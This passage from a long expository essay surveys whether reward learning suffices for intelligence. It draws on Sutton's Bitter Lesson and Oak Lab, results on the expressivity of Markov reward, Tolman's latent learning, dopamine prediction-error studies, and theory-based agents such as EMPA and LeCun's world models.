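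Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among behaviours the learner already produces. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be, because it never does either for reward to strengthen. Pigeons were a fortunate choice for Skinner because they peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward. AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's self-play from Go to chess and the Japanese game shogi, had similar help from its designers, including the rules, a way of representing the board and a search procedure. Roitblat concludes that much of the intelligence came from the designers, and that there is no evidence the program could learn even Monopoly.

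He is right about AlphaZero. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, worked with less help in 2019. It learned its own model of how each game works and played about as well, although its designers still gave it the list of legal moves in the current position.

The point about selection is weaker as a general objection, because the behaviour that earns the reward doesn't have to exist in advance as a whole. A language model can combine tokens from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 into texts that nobody has written. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that professionals came to admire, though it had estimated only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Reward can select new behaviour made by combining small actions, though Loosemore's problem of finding the useful combinations remains.

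### Building in less

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their methods, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses much more computation overtakes theirs. Sutton names two methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving as computers get cheaper.

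Chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game. They were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning succeeded at Go. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, methods based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to find edges and simple solid shapes, and later got much better results from networks that learned what to look for.

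Sutton makes the most direct argument for doing without a theory of the mind. He thinks the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetry. He says they should build in only the methods that let an agent discover such things for itself.

Sutton's history understates the role of human knowledge. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, scored positions using about 8,000 features, many of which its makers had worked out with grandmasters. In his reply, "A Better Lesson" (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that the vision networks Sutton praises also contain a human idea. They use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, so that a cat is processed the same way in the left corner as in the right.

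The history of convolution since then favours Sutton. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a network that leaves out most of it. Their network did worse than a good convolutional one when trained on about a million images, but slightly better when first trained on 300 million. The human knowledge built into convolution had acted as a substitute for data, and became less useful as the data grew. This is good evidence about accuracy, which is what the researchers measured, but it doesn't show that a designer can predict how a system will behave in an unfamiliar situation without an account of what it has learned.

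### Scale with human text

Many people saw language models as the next example of Sutton's lesson. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its size, training data and training computation all grow. Developers could therefore improve models without adding any linguistics. The error was roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large had an error about 16% lower, provided it had enough data and computation.

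Sutton doesn't accept these models as an example, because their training text is human knowledge supplied in bulk. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his argument from June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, so it can't make real discoveries. His criticism applies to pre-training, where the model learns what people would write and gets no signal about whether that writing works. It applies less well to the systems developers now build, which add reinforcement learning and outside checks to a pre-trained model and have produced new mathematics.

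The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, thinks that Sutton's contrast is too sharp and that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning. Predicting a word can count as an RL task one token long. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25. If it guessed a token and earned a reward of 1 for being right, its average policy-gradient update would point in the same direction as the pre-training update and be a quarter of the size, because it would be right a quarter of the time. But in pre-training the next word is the one the human author wrote, whatever the model would have guessed. The model therefore never finds out what its own choices lead to, which is the part of learning Sutton cares about most.

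Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, accepts much of the contrast but draws a different conclusion. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data...*, he compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, as opposed to animals that grow up through experience, and considers them a legitimate kind of intelligence to build. Starting from a record of what humans have said and done is an obvious advantage for an engineer who wants human-like decisions, but it hinders Sutton's aim of understanding how any mind could discover things.

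### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating human data can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't take an agent far beyond them, and that developers are running out of text good enough to improve a strong model. Their example of an alternative to imitation is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, using a proving system to check them. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

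The experiential agents they imagine would operate in one continuous stream of experience, perhaps for years, while the chatbots of the time usually handled short conversations and carried little or nothing from one to the next. The agents could accept a loss today for a gain next month, and they would act through software, sensors and machines as well as conversation.

The agent's rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they measure what happened after it acted. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is judging in advance, and an agent trained on that approval can't discover a better recipe if the expert doesn't recognise that it is better. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward. Exam results, profit, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels could also serve as grounded rewards.

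No single measurement covers everything a user might ask for, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then gradually adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user is. They hope this would correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage, but admit that there is no guarantee and that such agents would give people fewer opportunities to intervene. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes that this would work.

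They also expect these agents to stop thinking like people. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could correct it. They argue that human language is unlikely to be the best medium for thought, so an agent that learned how to think from experience might find a better one. If they are right, learning from experience would make agents more competent but their decisions less human-like, and people would find it harder to check the agents' reasoning.

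AlphaProof is a favourable example for reward and scale because its proving system checks whether a proof is valid, and the program can easily try again millions of times. No instrument measures health or learning that exactly, and someone who gives bad health advice can't take it back and try again.

### Oak Lab and learned models

In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation for all this. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Sutton was calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". He and his former student Khurram Javed had just left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on about 20 watts, roughly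 what a human brain uses.

Their main reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep updating its approximations for the part it is in. A model that stops learning when its developers release it can't do that. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, adds that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, whereas most deep learning trains on large stored datasets.

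The same hypothesis explains why Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Developers generate this data with models or simulators to make up for the shortage of human text. Sutton argues that any simulation is tiny compared with the world and that nobody can synthesise other people's minds. Somebody also has to decide what data to generate, which brings human judgement back in. The published evidence is mixed, as The Next Web points out. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the last. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if developers add synthetic data to the human data instead of replacing it. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens. Synthetic data works best in maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. Sutton's argument is stronger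 where nobody can check the answers, which includes most decisions that involve other people.

He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. That figure is an impression, and nobody has proposed a way to measure it. He also says there that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation.

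Continual backpropagation has been tested mostly on a problem related to forgetting, the loss of the ability to learn. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a standard network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. With some settings, it got 89% right on an early task and only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers. The network had lost much of its ability to learn new tasks, in addition to forgetting old ones. Continual backpropagation prevents this loss by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values, so that the network always has some fresh ones. The result shows that ordinary gradient descent isn't enough for an agent that never stops learning, but it doesn't establish whether the same ideas also cure forgetting.

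Learned models are central to Sutton's approach. The abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture* calls for world models, planning and high-level knowledge, and describes OaK (short for "options and knowledge") as model-based RL in which every part keeps learning. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report on a talk Sutton gave that July, includes his example of a question that a model should be able to answer, "If I take this job, will I be happy?", which shows that he doesn't just mean a physics simulator.

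Nobody could answer that by predicting muscle movements one at a time. In OaK, the agent picks out important features of its situation and sets itself the subproblem of bringing each one about. The skill that solves a subproblem is an option, and the agent learns where each option tends to lead. It can then plan in large steps, such as taking a job or moving house. Sutton told a group of journalists at the same event that babies do something similar. According to *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he said that a baby plays with a toy until there is nothing more to learn from it and then turns to something else, and he suggested giving agents an internal reward for their own progress in learning.

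OaK has many parts for a design by Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. RL researchers on the podcast TalkRL agreed that an agent needs many of these abilities, but asked whether designers should build them in or trust a good enough learner to develop them. Sutton could answer that OaK contains methods of discovery but no discoveries, as his essay recommends. But deciding that a mind should set itself subproblems and plan with options is already a fairly specific theory of how minds work. Sutton said in July that nobody can build OaK yet, and that general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

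### Thoughts as behaviour

When Hanson said that "Reward is enough" reminded him of Skinner, Sutton answered that behaviourists refused to talk about what goes on inside, whereas RL researchers study almost nothing else. Sutton's description of behaviourists fits methodological behaviourism, but Skinner's own radical behaviourism allows for inner events, and a radical behaviourist can claim modern AI as a success.

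In Skinner's view, thinking is behaviour too small for anyone else to see. A child who has learned to do sums aloud can later do them silently, and the consequences that shaped the spoken steps go on shaping the silent ones. In 1981 he compared this process with natural selection, which also produces complicated results without a plan, by keeping what works.

Training with reward fits this description surprisingly well. A language model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, and the developer can hide those pages from the user. Rewarding the answer also strengthens the hidden reasoning, and gradient descent serves as the law of effect.

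The comparison has limits, because neither Thorndike nor Skinner had anything like gradient descent's calculation of whether to strengthen or weaken each connection. Pre-training also involves no consequences, so the law of effect doesn't apply to it. Its nearest equivalent in conditioning theory is instead Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model, in which animals learn from the difference between what they expected and what happened.

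The defence also risks being empty in the way Chomsky complained of, since anyone who counts every inner event as behaviour can attribute it to some forgotten reinforcement. This is less of a problem with a trained network, because its developers can record every reward it receives, which no psychologist has done for a human speaker, and retrain it with different rewards to see what changes.

Johan Lind, who studies animal behaviour at Stockholm University, thinks biologists have underrated learning by association. In "What can associative learning do for planning?" (2018), he described an "associative learning paradox", in which researchers who study animal intelligence dismiss such learning as too simple to explain flexible behaviour, while AI researchers use it to beat people at chess.

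Lind tested whether reward learning could explain the results of two famous experiments. In one, ravens picked out a tool and kept it for a puzzle box they would get later, and the experimenters concluded that ravens plan. Lind simulated a learner that couldn't imagine the future. Because the tool had led to food before, it acquired value, and the simulated animal chose it even with no box in sight. Its choices followed the main patterns in the data. The experiments therefore can't rule out this simpler explanation, though ravens may still plan.

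His chess example is less convincing, because AlphaZero combined what it had learned with a built-in search. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero gives some idea of how much each contributed. With search, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. The trained network alone, choosing each move without looking ahead, had 3,055, close to the rating of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. So a network can play Go at a professional level by something like trained intuition, though this network had learned from the results of searches.

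Pigeons are a cleaner test because nobody can give them a search procedure. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons rewarded with food could learn to peck at photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. In 2023 Edward Wasserman and colleagues at the University of Iowa addressed Lind's paradox directly. They showed pigeons patterns, such as stripes of varying width and tilt, and rewarded them with a food pellet for pecking the correct one of two buttons. On easier tasks, accuracy rose from about 55% to 95%. On the hardest, which no simple rule would solve, it reached 68%. The pigeons could reach these levels by learning from reward and error, without the verbal rules that people often try first.

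An earlier experiment is more informative about reliability. Richard Levenson and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons to tell cancerous from healthy breast tissue under a microscope. Within about two weeks the birds were about 85% accurate, and they did nearly as well on new slides. The combined choice of several birds was right 99% of the time. The researchers then tried suspicious masses on mammograms, which are hard even for radiologists. The birds eventually memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones. Reward had taught them a general skill for the slides but not for the mammograms, and the researchers could tell the difference only by testing them on new images.

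### What a single number can express

This approach also depends on what Sutton calls the reward hypothesis, the assumption that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the total of a single number. He told Hanson that it took him many years to become comfortable with it. David Abel and colleagues tested it mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Two of them, Precup and Singh, had also co-written "Reward is enough".

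A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues found simple goals that such a reward can't express. Their smallest example has only two states and two actions.

Suppose a café serves one lunch and one dinner a day, and each can be soup or pasta. The owner wants the two meals to be different and doesn't mind which dish comes first. Dinner follows lunch whatever the café serves, so actions don't affect the next state. A Markov reward assigns a number to each dish at each meal: a for soup at lunch, b for pasta at lunch, c for soup at dinner and d for pasta at dinner.

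| Lunch | Dinner | Total reward for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Pasta | a + d |
| Pasta | Soup | b + c |
| Soup | Soup | a + c |
| Pasta | Pasta | b + d |

The owner wants both of the varied menus to score higher than both of the repetitive ones. If they did, the two varied totals would add up to more than the two repetitive totals. But both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of numbers can work. For example, if a and d are 1 and the others are 0, soup then pasta scores 2, but pasta then soup scores 0 and comes last. Discounting doesn't help, because it reduces the reward for dinner by the same factor in every row.

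A designer who notices the problem can easily fix it by including what the café served at lunch in the state at dinner, then giving a reward of 1 for a different dish. The example shows that whether a reward can express a goal depends on what the designer puts into the state. It doesn't refute the use of reward in general. For environments with a finite number of states, Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

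Michael Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), identified exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, including gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. Four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory. The agent can compare any two options. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Small enough changes in probability don't reverse its preferences. And if it prefers one option to another, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome.

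The fifth condition concerns time. In effect, an earlier event may shrink, by a discount factor, the difference in value between two ways of continuing, but it can't create or reverse a difference. The café owner's preferences break this condition. Soup and pasta are equally good dinners on their own, but not after a lunch of soup. If the state at dinner includes the lunch, "soup after soup" and "soup after pasta" become different dinners, and the owner's preferences meet the condition again.

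People don't reliably meet the condition about added chances. In a problem the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No set of values for the three sums makes both choices maximise expected reward. A designer could still train an agent to make both choices by rewarding it for choosing what people choose, but it would then be maximising agreement with people, not the value of the money.

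## The case that reward learning needs added structure

Choices like those in Allais's problem suggest that people do more than maximise the total of one number. Many psychologists and some engineers accept that reward shapes behaviour, but think decisions also depend on maps of the surroundings, memories of particular events, beliefs about causes and feelings about how things are going. Most of their evidence comes from experiments in which a creature that learned only from reward would behave differently from one that also had any of these.

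### Mazes without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions once a day. Some rats found food at the end every day and improved steadily. Others never found any and improved very little. A third group found nothing for ten days, then found food on day 11. On day 12 they did as well as the rats that had been fed every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

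Simple model-free learning can't easily explain this. A one-step TD learner, like the coffee-making agent, moves value back by one step on each run. The maze had 14 junctions, so such a learner would need about 14 rewarded runs before the food affected its choice at the first junction, while the rats needed one. A learner that credits the whole route at once would be quicker, but it would also strengthen every wrong turn it took on day 11.

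Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout from the start without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman thought reinforcement affects whether an animal uses what it has learned, not whether it learns. A behaviourist can object that no rat went entirely unrewarded. *Tell me why* attributes the slight improvement of the never-fed rats to the small reward of getting out of the maze. Perhaps that reward taught all the rats the route, and food only gave them a reason to hurry. But this explanation also separates what a rat knows from what it does, which was Tolman's main point.

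Tolman later called this knowledge a "cognitive map", but the evidence that rats have a full map, one that lets them work out a direction they have never travelled, is weaker than the evidence for latent learning. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked the path and offered a fan of new ones. Of the 53 rats that chose, 19 took the path leading almost straight to where the food had been. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments of this kind and found shortcut-taking above chance in only 17% of them. In about a third, the animals preferred paths next to the one they already knew. The latent-learning result still holds, because a rat can know where each turn leads without having a full map.

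### Two choices and a rare event

A game can separate model-free from model-based choice in people. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people play such a game for 201 rounds. In each round, the player first chose between two symbols, here called A and B. A led to, say, a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B had the reverse odds. On the coloured screen, the player chose between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

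Suppose a player chooses A, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again because a win followed that choice. A model-based learner raises its estimate of blue's value and becomes more likely to switch to B, which leads to blue more often. If the estimated value of blue rises by 0.10, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07.

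| Last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Leans towards repeating | Leans towards repeating |
| Rare screen, win | Leans towards repeating | Leans towards switching |
| Usual screen, no win | Leans towards switching | Leans towards switching |
| Rare screen, no win | Leans towards switching | Leans towards repeating |

The players did some of both. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. In the model that fitted best, the median player gave 61% of the weight to model-free values and 39% to model-based ones, though individuals varied a great deal.

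Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, reflected model-based predictions as well as the model-free prediction errors they had expected to find alone. The model-based predictions were reflected more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. This counts against the view that reward learning and planning happen in separate parts of the brain.

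The 61% could change with the game's rewards and instructions. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that players gained little from planning in the original game, and that a newer version rewards it more. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that players who received fuller instructions planned nearly all the time. Some of the apparent reward learning in earlier studies may have come from people misunderstanding the game.

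### What dopamine neurons signal

The best biological evidence for TD learning is still the dopamine finding that Schultz and colleagues reported in 1997 from recordings in monkeys. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55% to 80% of the neurons in those experiments followed the pattern of a TD error. They fired more for an unexpected reward, at their usual rate for a fully expected one, and less when an expected reward didn't come.

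Later experiments tested whether these signals cause learning. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, it normally learns nothing about a light added to the tone, because the food is no surprise. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial error signal by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons as the food arrived, the rats did learn about the light.

Researchers now dispute whether TD error is the right description of dopamine activity. Many dopamine neurons don't behave as TD error predicts, and whether a neuron does depends partly on where in the brain it projects. In 2013 researchers also found that dopamine rises steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the classical TD error should then be zero. TD learning can account for the rise if value climbs more and more steeply near the goal, which Dudhabhate and Costa consider a simple adjustment.

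A newer result is harder to explain with reward learning alone. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other 600. The 60-second group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the 600-second group about 9, so both took roughly the same total time. With the longer wait, the dopamine response to the tone also appeared in about a tenth as many trials (3.6 instead of 36).

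In a standard TD model, the modeller picks the step size, so the model doesn't require each trial to count ten times as much when trials are ten times rarer. Burke and colleagues prefer a retrospective account, in which the animal works out which events tend to come before a reward once the reward arrives. A TD learner instead predicts at each event what will follow.

Qian and colleagues tested the two accounts by giving animals extra rewards. Rewards that arrived without warning weakened the animals' response to the original signal more than rewards that had their own signal, which favours the prediction account. In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that the animals may have treated the two signals as partly interchangeable, which would have protected the original link. The question is still open. Both sides accept that dopamine helps animals learn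 from reward, but their experiments on mice that lick when they hear a tone show little about how people make decisions.

### Habit and working memory

Even simple trial and error may involve less value learning than researchers thought. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) analysed seven datasets covering 594 people. In the basic task, a person sees a picture, presses one of three keys and learns whether it was correct. Each block contains two to six pictures. People learn almost perfectly with two pictures but much more slowly with six, because working memory can actively hold only a few things at once.

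Earlier models assumed that model-free RL handled the rest of the learning. Collins tested this by looking at people's mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. If failure lowers a key's value, someone who has tried one wrong key should prefer the other next time. People did avoid their earlier mistakes in blocks with few pictures, but with six pictures they showed no sign of doing so in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets, people's later mistakes in large blocks tended to repeat their earlier ones.

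The model that fitted best combines working memory with a slow habit process that strengthens the link between a picture and a key each time that key is chosen, whether the choice succeeds or fails. The habit process follows Thorndike's law of exercise but not his law of effect. For example, if a link has a strength of 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, a value learner moves the strength towards 0 after a mistake, to 0.45. The habit process moves it towards 1, to 0.55, as it would after a success.

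On its own, such a habit process performs at chance. But working memory leads people to press the right keys more often, so the habit process strengthens mostly right answers. The combined behavior looks like reward learning, although neither part is an RL algorithm in the usual sense. Collins found the same in a version of the task where 34 people sometimes got misleading feedback. She doesn't rule out that RL contributes. A model that adds RL to the other two processes fits less well but can reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and RL may matter more in other tasks.

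Researchers who leave working memory out of a model can mistake its effects for something else. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, fitted a standard RL model to 187 young people doing a similar task. Their learning rate seemed to rise with age when the task used five pictures, but not when it used three. Adding working memory to the model resolved the conflict, because participants learned mostly through working memory when there were only three pictures.

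A study of a different task also found that storing a single value per option isn't enough. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points. Their best RL model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people outside its training data, compared with 25% for guessing. Replacing its formulas with neural networks that could learn any update rule, but still kept one value per option, raised this to only 60.8%. A recurrent network, which can store any information about past rounds, reached 68.3%. The RL model was therefore limited by what it stored, and a better update formula wouldn't have helped much.

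Incremental learning still has a role, though. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes an automated search for programs that predict people's choices in a task with the same scoring. In the resulting program, the latest reward replaces the old value of the option a person chose, as if the person were holding that reward in working memory. The values of the other options change gradually.

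### Intuitive theories and video games

The engineering case for added structure starts from how quickly people learn. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people bring intuitive theories to every task. Even infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another, and they expect agents to have goals.

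Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, a deep RL program, played for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. Later versions came close to the human score, but only after just as much play. Lake and colleagues also pointed out that a person who knows the game can immediately play to lose, or try to get near 300 points without going over. A network that has learned only which actions raise the score can't switch to these goals without more training.

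*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent along these lines called EMPA. It starts with a language for describing how each kind of object in a game moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. With only ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA weighs these descriptions by how well they explain what it has observed. It explores by trying to make kinds of objects touch that it hasn't yet seen touch, and it plans by simulating what would happen if the most probable description were true.

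Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people and two deep RL programs on 90 simple games, in which every object was a plain coloured square. They measured how many levels each player finished and how many steps each player took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. DDQN, an improved DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. People and EMPA could finish within 500 steps. DDQN needed 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

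EMPA had large advantages over DDQN. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas DDQN normally has to work from the screen. More importantly, its language for describing games was part of the language in which the games were written, so the true rules were nearly always among its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't know how well the approach would work elsewhere, and they don't consider DDQN a serious theory of how people learn. In their most informative test, they replaced EMPA's purposeful exploration with mostly random moves. It then failed about as often as DDQN, so knowing what to try next mattered as much as knowing how to plan.

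Momchil Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues looked for such theories in the brain in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (2023). They scanned people playing games of this kind and compared the scans with EMPA's changing estimate of the rules. Activity in the prefrontal cortex matched the content of EMPA's theory. When EMPA revised its rules, activity changed there and in visual areas at the back of the brain. This supports theory-based learning as a description of people, but other models fit brain scans too. In 2021 Logan Cross and colleagues found that the inner layers of a DQN predicted activity in visual and parietal areas while people played Atari games.

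### A world model learned by watching

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also wants planning and a world model but doesn't want to write the model's language by hand. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent with separate modules. It uses its world model to pick the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. Some of the cost is built in, like pain or hunger, and a trainable critic estimates how much of that built-in cost is still to come. LeCun would keep RL to a minimum because it takes too many trials.

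The world model in LeCun's design learns mostly from observation. It compresses its input into a more abstract representation and predicts the next representation, rather than every pixel of a video, because details such as how each leaf on a tree will move can't be predicted. The representation can leave out those details and keep more useful information, such as a car coming round the corner.

LeCun's group at Meta tested part of this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, with no reward in either stage. The model could then control arms in laboratories absent from its training data, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and move an unfamiliar object. In March 2026 LeCun, Lucas Maes and others presented LeWorldModel, which has only about 15 million parameters. It trains on pixels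 in a few hours on a single graphics card, and can plan simple simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position.

These systems are good evidence that prediction without reward can produce a model useful for planning. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of the proposal, because V-JEPA 2 worked towards an image of the finished task that a person supplied, while an agent with built-in drives would have to choose its own goals.

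### Emotions as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that human emotions are something like a value function built in by evolution. He was discussing models that reason for a long time and get a reward only at the end. A value function could warn such a model halfway through that its approach isn't working, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game.

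Sutskever described a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name him, but the story closely resembles that of a patient known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Surgeons had removed a tumour and part of EVR's frontal lobes. He still scored very well on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt after a bad business venture and could spend hours comparing restaurants without picking one. Damasio later argued that such patients can list their options but don't feel that any of them is better.

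The case shows that the kind of intelligence tests measure isn't enough for ordinary decisions. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because the surgery removed tissue that also has other functions. Patients with similar damage do badly at a gambling task in which the decks that pay well at first lose money overall. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and such patients then did as well as healthy people. At least in that task, their difficulty may have been in changing a preference they had already learned.

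Sutskever also concedes a good deal to the other side. Value functions are a standard part of RL, and he said that an agent without one would still learn, only more slowly. He adds the idea that people are born with some of their values. Engineers can also let an agent learn to value signals. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) simulated navigating agents that attach value to radio signals, as Pavlov's dogs did to a bell. These agents adapted faster than agents that learned only the value of actions.

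### Whether training could supply the structure

Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* for leaving such structure to learning. Tsividis and colleagues don't dispute that this could work. They hope other researchers will find ways for networks to acquire the assumptions built into EMPA, and they say that how much people acquire from experience is an open question.

Most of the experiments on animals and people can't show where the added structure comes from, because their subjects' minds had already developed. Tolman's rats had explored before they found food, and Daw's players were adults. Their behaviour is evidence that a developed decision-maker uses more than stored values. The comparison between EMPA and DDQN has a similar limit. It measures the advantage of starting with useful assumptions, but a program that had learned the same assumptions from thousands of earlier games might have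 done just as well.

Simulations are more useful here because researchers know exactly what they put in. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) reproduced latent learning with an agent that started without a map. As it wanders, the agent learns how often it visits each place after each move, giving less weight to later visits. Suppose its number for the food box is 0.6 after a left turn and 0.2 after a right turn. When it finds food worth 5 in the box, it multiplies each number by 5, so the left turn is immediately worth 3 and the right turn 1. After 50 runs without reward, the agent learned the route faster than one that had food in place from the start, including in a maze like Tolman's.

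The agent learns those numbers by a TD rule that predicts visits instead of reward. This supports Sutton's view, since a general learning method produced the map. But Menezes and colleagues chose what the agent should predict, and what it learned depended on how it had explored. Exploring towards the future food site helped more than exploring at random, as it does in real rats.

Training on reward alone can also produce the planner's pattern in the two-step game. In 2018 Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used model-free RL to train a recurrent network on many rounds of a similar task, then froze its connections. The network still adapted through its internal activity, and it tended to switch after a rewarded rare transition. So the same pattern in people doesn't show that they evolved a planner. The network did need memory and a great deal of practice at one kind of game, however.

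The gap in learning speed has narrowed too. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns a model of each game and uses it to search. After two hours of play, its average score across 26 Atari games was well above that of human testers. Its designers gave it a way to learn a model and a search procedure, but no definition of an object. In 2025, Zergham Ahmed, Tenenbaum, Gershman and colleagues returned to explicit theories, using a language model to write much of the theory as code. Pre-training on human text provided some of the knowledge that EMPA's designers had supplied by hand.

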